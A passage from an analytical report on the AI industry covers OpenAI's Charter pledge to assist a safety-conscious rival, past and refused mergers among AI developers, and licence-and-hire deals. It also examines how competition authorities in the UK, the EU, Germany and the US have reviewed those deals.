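But these forecasts are about whether anyone will build AGI, and the clause applies only if another project is ahead of OpenAI. Anthropic is the most plausible candidate for OpenAI's help, since it is at or near the frontier and was founded by people who had pressed OpenAI on safety. Google is less likely, since according to the *New Yorker*, Altman won Musk's early support for OpenAI by arguing that Google should not be the company to build advanced AI. xAI also seems unlikely, since Musk controls it and has sued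 OpenAI. Helping a Chinese developer would be close to impossible politically. In September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent rejected even a pause, saying that if China pulled ahead on AI "then nothing else matters".

It is hard to show that Anthropic is ahead in the sense the clause requires. OpenAI said in September that Astra had overtaken Anthropic's models (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI says Astra beats Anthropic. Read the caveat underneath*). Such leads have been short, and released models are an uncertain guide to who is ahead. Within a week of Astra's release, OpenAI revealed that a more powerful, unreleased model had solved one of the Millennium Prize problems. If OpenAI declared that its own model was AGI, the announcement would meet the time test more clearly than any other, but no rival could then build AGI before OpenAI, and on the Charter's wording the promise would lapse.

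Anthropic is safety-conscious if the term means taking the dangers of AI seriously and working on them, but no developer, including OpenAI, qualifies if it means having them under control. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who left Anthropic in September 2026, wrote that "neither company is acting responsibly". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, supported Coxon's warning. He believes Anthropic is trying its best but does not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at maximum speed for much longer.

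The situation OpenAI said it feared in 2018 has come about, and its own chief scientist has described it publicly. It is much more doubtful that the formal condition for stopping has been met, because OpenAI is not clearly behind. The argument that OpenAI should stop now depends on reading the clause to cover any careful rival that is roughly level with it. On that reading, two level developers that had both made the pledge would each have to help the other, and the clause has no rule for deciding which should stop.

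If OpenAI joined Anthropic, two of the strongest developers would work as one, and Google would probably become the main check on them.

### Why such a pledge is hard to keep

A developer gives up the most by keeping the promise when it is nearly level with its competitor. With a 5% chance of reaching AGI first, it gives up little by stopping, but with a 45% chance it gives up almost half the value of getting there first. A developer that is close behind can also offer better researchers and techniques than one that is far behind, so its help would be most useful when it has the strongest reason to decide that the condition hasn't been met. OpenAI would be making that decision about its own competitor, with a great deal of money at stake.

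Investors would probably resist as well. They invested expecting OpenAI to compete, and the $110 billion round of February 2026 gave them much more to lose. Under the current structure, a two-thirds vote of shareholders can remove directors, although shareholders other than the Foundation can't remove more than a third of the board in any twelve months. The Foundation has a financial interest too. Its stake was worth about $130 billion in late 2025, according to the group Not For Private Gain. The Foundation also holds a warrant that gives it more shares if the company's share price rises at least tenfold within 15 years, which the group fears could lead it to favour speed over caution.

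The other developer would have to accept OpenAI's help, which would mean taking in recent competitors and trusting them with its most valuable secrets. Murgia (2026), in *Can AI’s leaders really put aside rivalry for the common good?*, describes a deep schism between OpenAI and Anthropic that has fed the race. Competition law might also forbid such an agreement.

It is unclear who could force OpenAI to act on the promise if it refused. The table draws on the California memorandum and on Not For Private Gain's reading of OpenAI's certificate of incorporation.

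| Who | What they could do | What limits them |
|---|---|---|
| The company's board | Decide to stop, and negotiate terms with the other project | Shareholders can remove some directors |
| OpenAI Foundation | Appoint and remove the company's directors, and approve or refuse a sale of material assets | All but one of its directors also sat on the company's board in late 2025 |
| Attorneys general of California and Delaware | Go to court over the concessions, or over the Foundation directors' duty to the mission | California's memorandum requires OpenAI to publish the Charter, and has no separate duty to assist |
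| The rival developer | Accept or decline an offer of help | It is not a party to the memorandum |
| Former staff and the public | Protest, and ask an attorney general to act | They are not parties either |

The attorneys general have the best chance of enforcing the pledge. They could argue that the Foundation's directors had failed in their duty to the mission by ignoring the Charter. They would have to persuade a judge that a particular rival was safety-conscious, close to AGI and ahead of OpenAI, and that the directors were unreasonable to think otherwise. In California, the Superior Court in San Francisco would hear a dispute over the memorandum, and the race to AGI might well be over before it ruled.

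OpenAI's handling of another promise is some evidence of how reliable its public commitments are. In 2023 the company pledged 20% of the computing power it had secured to date to a new team working on the control of superhuman AI. Four people who worked on or closely with the team told the *New Yorker* that it got between 1 and 2%, and OpenAI dissolved the team the following year. Some researchers believed that the company was keeping its better hardware for work that made money, which OpenAI disputes. The pledge specified an amount, and keeping it would have been a far smaller sacrifice than giving up the race. This is a single case, and it concerned OpenAI's own staff rather than a rival, but it is a reason to put little weight on the Charter's wording when predicting what OpenAI would do. According to Tech Brew, insiders told the *New Yorker* that the Charter no longer guides the company's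 behaviour.

The published clause is evidence that OpenAI made the promise and has not formally withdrawn it. That could still matter if the directors wanted to keep the promise, because they would need to defend handing a rival the company's most valuable assets. They could tell shareholders that the company had announced this possibility in 2018, and that two attorneys general had insisted on the Charter as a condition of the company's present form.

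## Mergers of AI developers that happened, and mergers that were refused

No merger has joined two independent frontier developers, and no developer has acted on an assist pledge, so there is no direct evidence of how such a combination would turn out. The nearest completed cases are mergers between companies or teams already controlled by the same person or company, and the purchase of a specialised start-up by a developer that was behind. Only two known proposals would have put rival frontier developers under the same control, and both failed within days.

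The completed deals offer some evidence of how much AI developers gain by sharing chips, staff and data, a figure the economic models could not provide. What the evidence shows depends on who held control before and after each deal, what the two sides pooled and how quickly, and whether the combined developer then gained on its rivals.

### Google Brain and DeepMind

Google bought DeepMind, then a small London start-up, in 2014. Silicon UK's *Alphabet To Merge AI Units Deepmind And Google Brain* gives the price as $500 million, though reports at the time ranged from $400 million to about $650 million. Facebook had also been interested. DeepMind's founders obtained promises of an ethics board and of no military use of their technology, and they kept setting most of their own research agenda from London. They also spent years asking for a more independent legal status, which Google finally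 refused in 2021. Google merged DeepMind's staff with its own nine years after buying the company.

Google merged DeepMind with Brain on 20 April 2023, less than five months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. Brain was an in-house research team whose members had helped invent the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models. Google had declared a "code red" over ChatGPT because it feared for its search business (Fortune, 2026). Alba and Love (2023), in *Playing catch up in A.I., Google merges its DeepMind and Brain research*, described the merger as the company's latest move to keep from falling behind. Google's own explanation was similar but more upbeat. Pichai and Hassabis, in *Google DeepMind*, wrote that one team with Google's computing resources behind it would "significantly accelerate our progress in AI". Hassabis (2023), in *Announcing Google DeepMind*, told staff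 that they needed to work faster and simplify how they made decisions.

Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's co-founder, became chief executive of the merged unit, Google DeepMind. Jeff Dean, Google's most senior AI researcher, became chief scientist and reported directly to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, rather than to Hassabis. Dean's first job was to lead work on a series of multimodal models (which handle images and sound as well as text) that became Gemini. Zoubin Ghahramani, who came from Brain, joined a research leadership team under DeepMind's Koray Kavukcuoglu. A new scientific board had members from both labs. DeepMind's people therefore held most of the direct authority in the merged unit.

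Alphabet controlled both teams before and after the merger, so nobody had to agree on a price or persuade outside shareholders. The merger added no new chips, since both teams already used Google's, but it let Google use more of them for a single family of models. A year later, in April 2024, other groups in Google Research were still building their own models. Pichai announced in *Building for our AI future* that they would move into Google DeepMind to concentrate "compute-intensive model building in one place". The teams behind Google's tools for outside developers followed in January 2025, according to Neowin (2025). The process took almost 21 months from the first announcement to that last transfer, even though it happened within one company and had the chief executive's support.

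In 2024 The Decoder relayed a report in *The Information* that the merger had not gone smoothly and that tensions remained. Hassabis had reportedly considered leaving Google before the merger, was frustrated by the focus on commercial products, and complained about employees going to OpenAI. PYMNTS's *Google Reportedly Moving DeepMind From Research to AI Products*, which draws on Bloomberg's reporting, describes growing fatigue among staff as the unit came under pressure to turn out products. Most of this comes from unnamed insiders, who may not be typical. In both accounts, researchers found it hard to become a product team, which would have been a problem with or without a merger.

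Google released the first Gemini models in December 2023, less than eight months after announcing the merger. Pichai later said that bringing the two teams together had helped speed up the work. Google eventually caught up. According to Fortune, Gemini 3 outperformed all its rivals in late 2025, about two and a half years after the merger, and this time OpenAI declared a code red.

Google's lead did not last. By August 2026 it was reorganising its AI work again, and Fortune reported stalled models, missed deadlines and burnt-out staff at Google DeepMind. One engineer told the magazine that Google usually responds to a failing project with a huge reorganisation that moves computing power and priorities around. Reuters reported in *Exclusive-Inside the Google executive moves that led to its big AI reshuffle* that Google considered itself at the frontier in areas such as video generation and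 was trying to catch up in others. After three years of common management, Google's cloud division and DeepMind still disagreed over who got the company's scarce AI chips, and senior people in the cloud division hoped that a new appointment for Kavukcuoglu would ease the tensions. In December 2026 Google is still one of the leading developers, but it has strong rivals.

The merger probably helped Google recover, but it is hard to say by how much. Google also had its own chips, a very profitable search business and two of the best research groups in the field, and it might have caught up by telling the two groups to cooperate. OpenAI and Anthropic reached the frontier without merging. The case does show that a merger of two top research groups, with ample money and chips, can fail to produce a lasting lead.

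### SpaceX and xAI

Elon Musk's rocket company, SpaceX, acquired his AI company, xAI, on 2 February 2026. The all-share deal valued SpaceX at $1 trillion and xAI at $250 billion, according to The Next Web's *All 11 xAI co-founders have now reportedly left Elon Musk’s AI company* (2026). Musk ran both companies beforehand and controls the combined one. In its *S-1/A* (2026), the prospectus for its stock-market listing, SpaceX accounts for the purchase as a transaction "between entities under common control", and it treats xAI's purchase of the social network X in March 2025 the same way.

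Common control made the deal quick, and Musk announced it as already done. The parties did not consult all the investors in the two companies, and no investment bank gave an opinion on whether the price was fair, as TaxProf Blog (2026) notes. Two rival developers with separate boards could hardly merge this way.

The stated purpose of the merger between SpaceX and xAI was to put solar-powered data centres in orbit. Berg (2026), in *Gibson Dunn, Sullivan & Cromwell Lead SpaceX, XAI Merger*, quotes Musk as arguing that power stations on Earth cannot meet AI's demand for electricity. SpaceX does not expect to start launching these satellites before 2028, so they have not yet contributed to Grok, xAI's family of models.

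The merger's more immediate benefit to xAI was money. Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s SpaceX Merger Provides Lifeline for Debt-Ridden xAI* (2026) says xAI's parent company had billions of dollars of debt and little revenue, much of it from Musk's other businesses. According to the prospectus, the AI business, which includes X, made an operating loss of $6.4 billion on revenue of $3.2 billion in 2025, and spent another $12.7 billion on data centres and other capital costs. SpaceX's satellite internet business made an operating profit of $4.4 billion that year. That would not have covered even the AI operating loss, but SpaceX could also sell shares to the public. Its listing in June raised $75 billion, according to Bloomberg Government's *SpaceX IPO Filing Draws Investor Scrutiny Over xAI Omissions* (2026).

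SpaceX had no frontier models, so its merger with xAI did not reduce the number of frontier developers. The merger may well have prevented a reduction, because an indebted xAI without a rich parent company might have had to close or sell itself to a competitor.

The merger did not keep xAI's senior researchers at the company. Two of Musk's eleven co-founders resigned in the second week of February, and all eleven had reportedly left by the end of March. In March, Musk wrote that xAI "was not built right first time around" and was starting again from the foundations. *Elon Musk admits xAI ‘wasn’t built right’ as only 2 co-founders remain* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that one of xAI's most ambitious projects, an AI agent meant to do any office job, was on hold after its leader left. A shareholder group later complained to the US Securities and Exchange Commission that SpaceX's listing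 documents did not mention the co-founders' departures. But the departures had begun in 2024, and The Next Web blames them on the way Musk ran the company, so little of the blame belongs to the merger.

xAI did have plenty of chips. In May 2026 SpaceX agreed to rent about 325,000 of them to Anthropic, a direct competitor, for $1.25 billion a month until May 2029. That comes to $15 billion a year, nearly five times what the AI business took in 2025. SpaceX said it had enough capacity for its own models as well, and either side can end the arrangement at 90 days' notice. Still, a developer that expected those chips to put it ahead of Anthropic would have had a strong reason to keep them. In the spring of 2026 xAI seems to have been shorter of researchers, data and customers than of computing power.

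### Cursor's data and Grok's recovery

SpaceX then bought Cursor, legally named Anysphere, which had two of those things. Cursor makes a popular tool for writing and editing code with AI. It also trained specialised coding models, but was not a frontier developer. Grok was behind its rivals at coding in particular, and xAI had already hired two Cursor employees, Andrew Milich and Jason Ginsberg, by March.

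SpaceX and Cursor made their deal in two steps. In April 2026 SpaceX agreed to supply Cursor with computing power and develop models with it, and obtained an option to buy the company for $60 billion in shares. A funding round five months earlier had valued Cursor at $29.3 billion. If SpaceX had turned down the option, it would have owed a $1.5 billion termination fee and $8.5 billion for services, all in cash once SpaceX had gone public. Bloomberg Law's *SpaceX Has Deal for Right to Acquire Cursor for $60 Billion* (2026) describes the deal as part of an effort to catch up in coding tools.

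SpaceX had 30 days from its listing to decide whether to buy Cursor, and took two trading days (Bloomberg Law, *SpaceX Pounces on $60 Billion Cursor Takeover Days After IPO*, 2026). It signed the deal on 16 June, subject to regulatory approval. Cursor's shareholders would receive SpaceX shares at the average price over the seven trading days before closing (Dina, *SpaceX makes its $60bn Cursor takeover official*, 2026). The deal closed on 14 August, about four months after the option agreement (Verdict, 2026). Cursor became a wholly owned subsidiary, so control passed from its shareholders to a company that Musk controls. Of the three completed mergers, this is the only one between companies with separate owners.

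Much of the pooling came before the purchase. SpaceX said in its prospectus that it wanted Cursor's data, which records what programmers ask for, how they correct the result and how they structure their software. Such records make good training material because a developer can check whether code works. Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.5*, from July, reports that the two companies trained that model together on trillions of tokens (words or parts of words) of Cursor's data. Cursor's staff also brought a system they had built in which large groups of AI agents construct practice problems for training. Some of these problems would have taken hundreds of engineers months to make. Cursor had also started developing a general-purpose office agent after it began leasing SpaceX's computing power, according to Kay, in *Cursor Is Developing an AI Agent to Compete With Claude Cowork*.

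Grok 4.5 came out on 8 July, eleven weeks after the companies announced their partnership and five weeks before the purchase closed. It beat Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 on several tests but was still behind the largest and newest models from Anthropic and OpenAI, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Grok 4.6 followed in August. It matched OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on a widely used composite of nine benchmarks, as Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.6* reports. The companies then trained Grok 4.7 on a larger base model, with more practice on tasks that take many hours. Cursor gives these scores, among others:

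| Kind of work | Grok 4.6 | Grok 4.7 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software engineering (DeepSWE) | 65.2% | 71.0% | 72.7% | 70.0% |
| Multi-hour terminal work | 20.3% | 37.6% | 37.3% | 57.9% |
| Electrical engineering | 53.0% | 64.0% | 39.4% | 56.4% |
| Legal work | 15.8% | 19.6% | 2.5% | 6.7% |
| Clinical reasoning | 48.5% | 56.7% | 60.5% | 62.1% |

Musk conceded in March that xAI's coding tools could not compete. Within the year, Grok was close to the best models on some kinds of work and ahead on a few. Grok 4.7 scored 1,695 on GDPval, a test built from real office tasks, a little behind Fable 5.1 (1,735) and well ahead of OpenAI's newer GPT-6 Astra (1,542).

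Grok gained on its rivals much faster after the Cursor deal than Google did after merging Brain and DeepMind. Cursor's data is a plausible cause, since Grok improved a lot at coding, but xAI was also rebuilding its research staff and training bigger models for longer. Grok 4.5 needed Cursor's data and engineers, and SpaceX had access to both before it owned Cursor, which suggests that a developer can get much of what it wants from another company by contract. Ownership gave SpaceX some assurance that Cursor would not later take the same data to a competitor.

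### Offers that developers refused

Musk had tried to combine AI organisations much earlier. In 2017 he was co-chair of OpenAI, which was then a nonprofit. Its leaders had concluded that donations would never pay for the computing power they needed, so they discussed setting up a for-profit company. According to an account OpenAI published in March 2024, along with emails from the time, Musk wanted a majority of the shares, initial control of the board and to be chief executive. The others refused because they thought no individual should have absolute control over OpenAI.

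Musk then suggested merging OpenAI into Tesla, which Musk also ran. In February 2018 Musk forwarded an email proposing that OpenAI "attach to Tesla as its cash cow", and told the others that only Tesla could hope to compete with Google. No price is public. OpenAI turned the idea down, and Musk left its board that month. OpenAI released the emails to defend itself against Musk's lawsuit, so it had reason to choose ones that helped its case, but Musk did write the comment about Tesla and Google. OpenAI got the money it needed from Microsoft instead. Musk founded xAI in 2023, so there was eventually one more frontier developer than there would have been after a merger.

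The second proposal came in November 2023, during the five days between OpenAI's dismissal of Sam Altman and his return. OpenAI's board approached Dario Amodei about running the company and merging it with Anthropic, and Amodei declined the job. Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist and one of its four remaining directors, described the episode under oath in October 2025. He recalled a call with Anthropic's leaders that weekend but was unsure which side had first suggested a merger. He opposed it but found the other directors more open to it. Anthropic raised practical obstacles, and the talks went no further. Neither side is known to have named a price.

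The OpenAI board's talks with Anthropic are the closest that two independent frontier developers are known to have come to merging, though the board mainly wanted a replacement for Altman. Four directors were enough to open the talks, but within days more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees had threatened to leave for Microsoft unless the board brought Altman back. If they had left, a merger would have given Anthropic OpenAI's model weights and contracts without most of the people who had built the models. Microsoft might also have blocked a merger, if it still had the approval rights it obtained in 2019.

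The largest of the refused offers came on 10 February 2025, when a group of investors led by Musk and including xAI bid $97.4 billion for the assets of the nonprofit that controls OpenAI. The *Wall Street Journal* reported that xAI might merge with OpenAI if the bid succeeded. Altman replied on X with a mocking offer to buy the social network for $9.74 billion. On 14 February OpenAI's board unanimously rejected the bid, and its chairman, Bret Taylor, said that OpenAI was not for sale.

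It is unclear how much Musk wanted to buy OpenAI. His lawyers told a court that his group would withdraw its bid if OpenAI stopped trying to become an ordinary for-profit company. The bid also made it harder for OpenAI to put a low value on the nonprofit's share during its restructuring. But OpenAI later said in court that Musk had asked Mark Zuckerberg about helping to finance the purchase, which suggests he was at least partly serious. Neither Zuckerberg nor Meta signed up. If the bid had succeeded, Musk would have directed both xAI and OpenAI.

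In 2025 Meta's Llama models had fallen behind, and it reportedly tried to buy Safe Superintelligence, the company Sutskever founded after leaving OpenAI. Investors had valued Safe Superintelligence at $32 billion that April, though it had no product. Sutskever refused, and wrote in July that the company was flattered by such attention but wanted to see its work through. Zuckerberg also reportedly approached Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, about buying her new company, Thinking Machines Lab. Murati declined. Neither her reasons nor the sums Meta had in mind are public. Despite the refusals, Meta later hired Safe Superintelligence's chief executive, Daniel Gross, and a co-founder of Thinking Machines, Andrew Tulloch.

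### Who sells, and who refuses

Only two of these combinations would have joined frontier developers under separate control, and neither went through.

| Combination | Under separate control before? | Both at the frontier? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brain and DeepMind, 2023 | No | Yes | Completed |
| SpaceX and xAI, 2026 | No | No | Completed |
| SpaceX and Cursor, 2026 | Yes | No | Completed |
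| Tesla and OpenAI, 2017–18 | Partly, as Musk co-chaired OpenAI | No | Refused |
| OpenAI and Anthropic, 2023 | Yes | Yes | Refused |
| Musk's group and OpenAI, 2025 | Yes | Yes, through xAI | Refused |
| Meta and Safe Superintelligence, 2025 | Yes | No | Refused |
| Meta and Thinking Machines, 2025 | Yes | No | Refused |

Most of the known reasons for refusing a merger concerned who would be in charge. OpenAI's leaders twice declined to put the organisation under Musk, and Sutskever wanted to finish the work independently. A higher price might not have changed any of these decisions. The economic models do not include such motives.

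Refusing has also been profitable, at least for OpenAI's nonprofit, which turned down $97.4 billion and by the end of the same year held a stake worth about $130 billion. It gained because investors were putting ever higher values on AI companies, whereas a target in the holdout problem gains because its rivals merge and competition eases while it waits. If valuations fell, that reason for refusing would disappear.

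The companies that sold were all short of something the buyer had. DeepMind wanted Google's money and computing power in 2014, and xAI was deep in debt in 2026. Cursor (2026) told its customers that joining SpaceX would give it the computing power to build stronger models. OpenAI was also short of money in 2018, but it found an investor who would provide it without taking over the company. A developer is therefore most likely to sell when it is running out of money or chips and cannot get them while staying independent.

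Eight cases are too few to estimate how often frontier developers would agree to merge, and most of them are poor matches for such a merger. The two closest matches both failed, but if every such proposal had an even chance of success, two would both fail a quarter of the time. Even with a 75% success rate, both would fail about 6% of the time, so the record doesn't rule out much. The record is also probably incomplete, since companies have little reason to publicise failed offers. Much of what is known about the proposals involving OpenAI came out only because Musk sued.

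The cases are somewhat more useful on speed. Google needed a year to bring all its model-building under one management, and about nine months more to add its developer-tools teams, though it owned everything involved. Two independent companies would probably need longer, because they would also have to reconcile different software, chips and pay, and win over shareholders and regulators. SpaceX and Cursor produced a joint model in eleven weeks, but they were adding one company's data to the other's training runs, which is much simpler than merging two research programmes. If AGI were a year away, two frontier developers that agreed to merge might not finish in time for the full merger to matter. They could still pool their chips for one large training run, or have the weaker one hand over its data and best techniques, and integrate the rest later.

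None of these cases involved a leading developer in serious financial trouble with no wealthy owner behind it. xAI came closest, but its founder controlled another company that could pay its bills. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has a parent company that could do this. If either ran short of money, it would have to turn to the public markets, to the cloud and chip companies that already hold stakes in it, or to a rival.

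## Deals that take a company's people and technology without buying it

A start-up that runs short of money can let a larger company hire its leaders and license its technology, without selling itself. Large technology companies have made at least eight such deals, or close variants, since March 2024. None has combined two frontier developers. But the deals are quick, and competition authorities usually review them only afterwards, if at all. A frontier developer that wanted to absorb another quickly might find such a deal easier than a merger.

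### How a licence-and-hire deal works

The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), which reviews mergers in the UK, published the fullest account of such a deal in *Microsoft Corporation's hiring of certain former employees of Inflection* (2024). The account covers Microsoft's deal with Inflection, a start-up that trained its own AI models. Most later deals have the same main parts.

The buyer takes a non-exclusive licence to the start-up's technology. The people it hires can then keep using what they built without exposing their new employer to a lawsuit, which is the reason Microsoft gave the CMA. Whether the licence is exclusive also matters under US law. Mintz's *AI Acquihires Under Fire* explains that the Hart-Scott-Rodino Act requires companies to notify the government before large acquisitions of "assets or stock". An exclusive licence can count as acquiring an asset because the owner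 gives up the right to use the technology or license it to anyone else, a right the start-up keeps under a non-exclusive licence.

The buyer pays a large sum, which the start-up can pass on to its investors. Without that money, the investors would hold shares in a company that had just lost its best people, and they might sue. Microsoft paid separately for a promise from Inflection and its shareholders not to bring claims over the hiring, and it made no job offers until it had that promise. Press reports at the time said Inflection's investors would get back 1.1 to 1.5 times what they had put in.

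The buyer then offers jobs to the founders and key staff individually. Hiring people is not an acquisition of assets or stock in the ordinary sense, so it needs no filing. Microsoft stressed that its offers did not depend on one another and that some of Inflection's employees stayed or went elsewhere.

After such a deal, the start-up keeps its name, technology and existing customers, but few of the people who could improve its products. Microsoft increased Inflection's credit line and temporarily lent it some of the start-up's former engineers. Keeping the start-up in business means the buyer doesn't have to serve its customers, and it supports the argument that no takeover has happened.

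Companies may choose these deals for reasons other than avoiding merger review. Microsoft told the CMA that buying Inflection outright made no sense because Microsoft already had a chatbot and did not want Inflection's chatbot, users or brand. A buyer that only hires the staff and licenses the technology also avoids taking on most of the start-up's debts and legal disputes.

### The deals of 2024 and 2025

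Most of the details below come from two letters from US senators. On 4 February, Elizabeth Warren, Ron Wyden and Richard Blumenthal urged the US antitrust agencies to examine these deals (U.S. Senate, 2026). In March, Warren and Blumenthal (2026) wrote to Nvidia, which dominates the market for AI chips, about its deals with two chip start-ups. The sum for Character.AI comes from press reports, and the details for Covariant from Amazon's announcement.

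| Buyer and target | Date | Reported sum | Who moved | What was left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, Inflection | March 2024 | $650 million | Two co-founders and almost all the staff | A company with a new chief executive, selling AI to businesses |
| Amazon, Adept | June 2024 | Not disclosed | Co-founders and other staff | A smaller company making software agents |
| Google, Character.AI | August 2024 | $2.7 billion | Both co-founders and some researchers | A chatbot service that stopped building its own large models |
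| Amazon, Covariant | August 2024 | Not disclosed | Three founders and about a quarter of the staff | A supplier of software for warehouse robots |
| Meta, Scale AI | June 2025 | Over $14 billion | Chief executive and other leading staff | A data supplier that lost its largest customer, Google, and cut 200 jobs |
| Google, Windsurf | July 2025 | $2.4 billion | Chief executive, a co-founder and research staff | A coding-tool company that Cognition bought within days |
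| Nvidia, Enfabrica | September 2025 | Over $900 million | Chief executive and other staff | Little public information |
| Nvidia, Groq | December 2025 | $17 billion or $20 billion | Founder, president and other staff | An independent company with a new chief executive |

In the Scale AI deal, Meta bought 49% of the shares instead of paying for a licence, and it hired the chief executive, Alexandr Wang, to lead its new AI lab. Customers treated Scale AI as part of Meta anyway and took their business elsewhere, and one investor compared what was left of the company to a "gutted fish".

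### Microsoft and Inflection

Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, started Inflection in 2022 with the researcher Karén Simonyan and the investor Reid Hoffman, who also sat on Microsoft's board. Inflection trained its own language models and offered Pi, a free chatbot designed to be warm and conversational. It had helped build what it called one of the largest computing clusters in the world. Microsoft had already invested in Inflection and lent it money.

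Pi never attracted many users. Microsoft told the CMA that subscriptions were unlikely to bring in enough money to develop future models. Microsoft and Inflection had a letter of intent by 1 March 2024 and announced the deal on 19 March. Suleyman became chief executive of a new division, Microsoft AI, and Simonyan its chief scientist. Their team moved to working on Microsoft's chatbot, Copilot.

Microsoft also acquired access to computing clusters, so the deal gave it people, technology and computing power, which are most of what a merger would combine. The deal took less than three weeks from the letter of intent. Google took almost 21 months to finish merging the AI teams it already owned, though that job was far larger.

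### OpenAI, Google and Windsurf

In the spring of 2025 OpenAI reportedly agreed to pay about $3 billion for Windsurf, the maker of a popular AI tool for programmers. The tool relied partly on Anthropic's Claude models, and in June, after the news of the deal, Anthropic cut most of Windsurf's direct access to them. Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan explained that it would be odd for the company to sell Claude to OpenAI.

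OpenAI also had a problem with Microsoft, its largest investor, which sells a rival coding tool, GitHub Copilot. Their contract at the time gave Microsoft access to OpenAI's intellectual property, which could have included Windsurf's after the purchase. The *Wall Street Journal* reported in June that OpenAI did not want Microsoft to get Windsurf's technology, and that the two companies were at odds over it. The purchase had not closed by 11 July, when OpenAI's exclusive right to negotiate expired.

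Google announced its own deal the same day. It bought no shares but paid $2.4 billion for a non-exclusive licence to Windsurf's technology. It also hired Windsurf's chief executive, Varun Mohan, its co-founder Douglas Chen and part of its research staff to work on Gemini's coding abilities. Most of Windsurf's roughly 250 employees stayed behind, and many of them reportedly stood to get nothing from Google's payment. Over the following weekend Cognition, which makes a competing AI coding agent, agreed to buy the rest of the company and promised that every remaining employee would share in the proceeds.

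Reports about the role of Microsoft's rights rely on unnamed sources, and other difficulties may have contributed. If the reports are right, a broad licence can obstruct an acquisition almost as effectively as a veto. Any developer considering a merger with OpenAI while Microsoft held such rights would have had to weigh the risk that its own secrets might also go to Microsoft.

The episode did not change the number of frontier developers. One of them, Google, gained some engineers, and another, OpenAI, failed to get them. Programmers had one fewer independent company to choose from, as they would have if OpenAI had completed its purchase.

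### Three European authorities and one review

The CMA investigated the Inflection deal although nobody had notified the CMA of it. UK law covers deals in which two "enterprises" come under common control, and it defines an enterprise as all or part of the activities of a business. Microsoft argued that it had not acquired an enterprise, only "factors of production" of the kind any employer can hire. The CMA disagreed because the team had arrived with shared projects, priorities and ways of working, which gave Microsoft more than it could have gained by recruiting the same number of people on the open market.

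The CMA added that acquiring the core team and its know-how would have been enough to bring the deal under UK review, even without the licence. The law firm Weil notes that the CMA had never before considered this kind of hiring in practice.

The CMA also had to show that the combined business supplied at least a quarter of some service in the UK. It measured share by visits to chatbot websites and counted ChatGPT's visits as Microsoft's, on the grounds that Microsoft could influence OpenAI's policy. This gave a combined share of 60 to 70%. Copilot and Pi had no more than 5% each, so on this measure the deal would have failed the test without ChatGPT.

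The CMA then cleared the deal on 4 September 2024. Pi ranked tenth among the 14 chatbots the CMA compared, far behind the ninth, and its share was not growing. Microsoft's internal documents contained no sign that the company had been watching Inflection closely or responding to its ideas.

Germany's competition authority, the Bundeskartellamt (2024), called the deal a "de facto takeover". The price exceeded €400 million, the threshold above which German merger law can cover the purchase of a company with low sales. But the target must also have substantial operations in Germany, and according to the Kluwer Competition Law Blog (2025), Pi had too few German users. The law firm Noerr reports that the authority's president, Andreas Mundt, has proposed lowering the threshold to €300 million and counting a company's likely future activity in Germany. The second change would matter more for AI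 start-ups, which can be valuable long before they have many customers.

The European Commission also regarded the agreements as a merger in substance. In a statement reproduced by IEU Monitoring (2024), it said the deal included all the assets needed to transfer Inflection's position in AI models and chatbots to Microsoft. Inflection was too small for the deal to need EU approval, but seven member states had asked the Commission to take the case anyway. A court ruling in an unrelated case, Illumina/Grail, then weakened the legal basis for such requests, and the Commission dropped the matter.

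All three authorities therefore treated the deal as a merger despite its structure. Germany and the EU could not review it because it did not meet their thresholds, which an ordinary purchase of Inflection would also have failed to meet. A takeover of a leading developer would easily meet them, so the structure would probably offer much less protection from review in Europe than the Inflection case suggests.

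### The American response

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) looked into the Inflection and Adept deals in 2024, and the Justice Department was investigating the Character.AI deal by May 2025. None of the deals had been reversed by January 2026. That month, the FTC's chair, Andrew Ferguson, told Bloomberg Television that his agency was beginning to examine such hiring. Singh reports in *US FTC to scrutinize Big Tech's talent acquisition deals, Bloomberg News reports* that Ferguson blamed the previous administration's aggressive enforcement for driving companies to such deals. Ferguson also said that no single rule could settle when hiring becomes an acquisition, as Mintz reports, and that the FTC might issue guidance.

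In their letter, the three senators called the Meta, Google and Nvidia deals "de facto mergers" and asked the agencies to block or reverse any that broke the law. They cited an existing federal rule that requires the agencies to disregard any device companies use to avoid a filing and to judge the substance of the deal instead. The rule applies only if the device was meant to avoid a filing, so a company with a believable commercial reason for the structure has a defence.

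The largest deal is now testing that rule. Groq designs chips for running AI models, not training them. On 24 December 2025, Nvidia announced that it would license Groq's technology and hire some of its executives, while Groq carried on under a new chief executive, as Bloomberg's *Nvidia Reaches Technology Licensing Deal With Startup Groq* (2025) reported. Warren and Blumenthal put the price at $20 billion, while Reuters' *DOJ probes Nvidia’s licensing deal with AI startup Groq, NYT reports* (2026) puts it at $17 billion. In their March letter, the two senators asked Nvidia's chief executive whether the deal was structured this way to avoid antitrust scrutiny.

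The *New York Times* revealed on 9 September 2026 that the Justice Department had been investigating the same question since shortly after the announcement and had sent Nvidia a formal request for information. The Department could seek a fine but is unlikely to try to undo the deal. Stanciuc (2026), in *The Justice Department is investigating whether Nvidia structured its Groq deal*, explains that the case is difficult because antitrust law usually tests for a change of control, which a non-exclusive licence does not cause. The Department would have to show that the licence and the hiring together worked as a merger. No charge or settlement appears to have followed by early December.

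A fine would hardly deter a buyer of this size. The maximum for failing to file is a little over $50,000 a day, so a year's delay would cost less than $20 million, about 0.1% of what Nvidia paid. Reversing the deal would be a real deterrent but might not be practical. A court can order a company to sell shares or a factory, but it can't send engineers back to their old employer or make them forget what they have since learned about Nvidia's plans. Nvidia had announced a processor using Groq's technology by March 2026, less than three months after the deal.

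### Rivals removed or rescued

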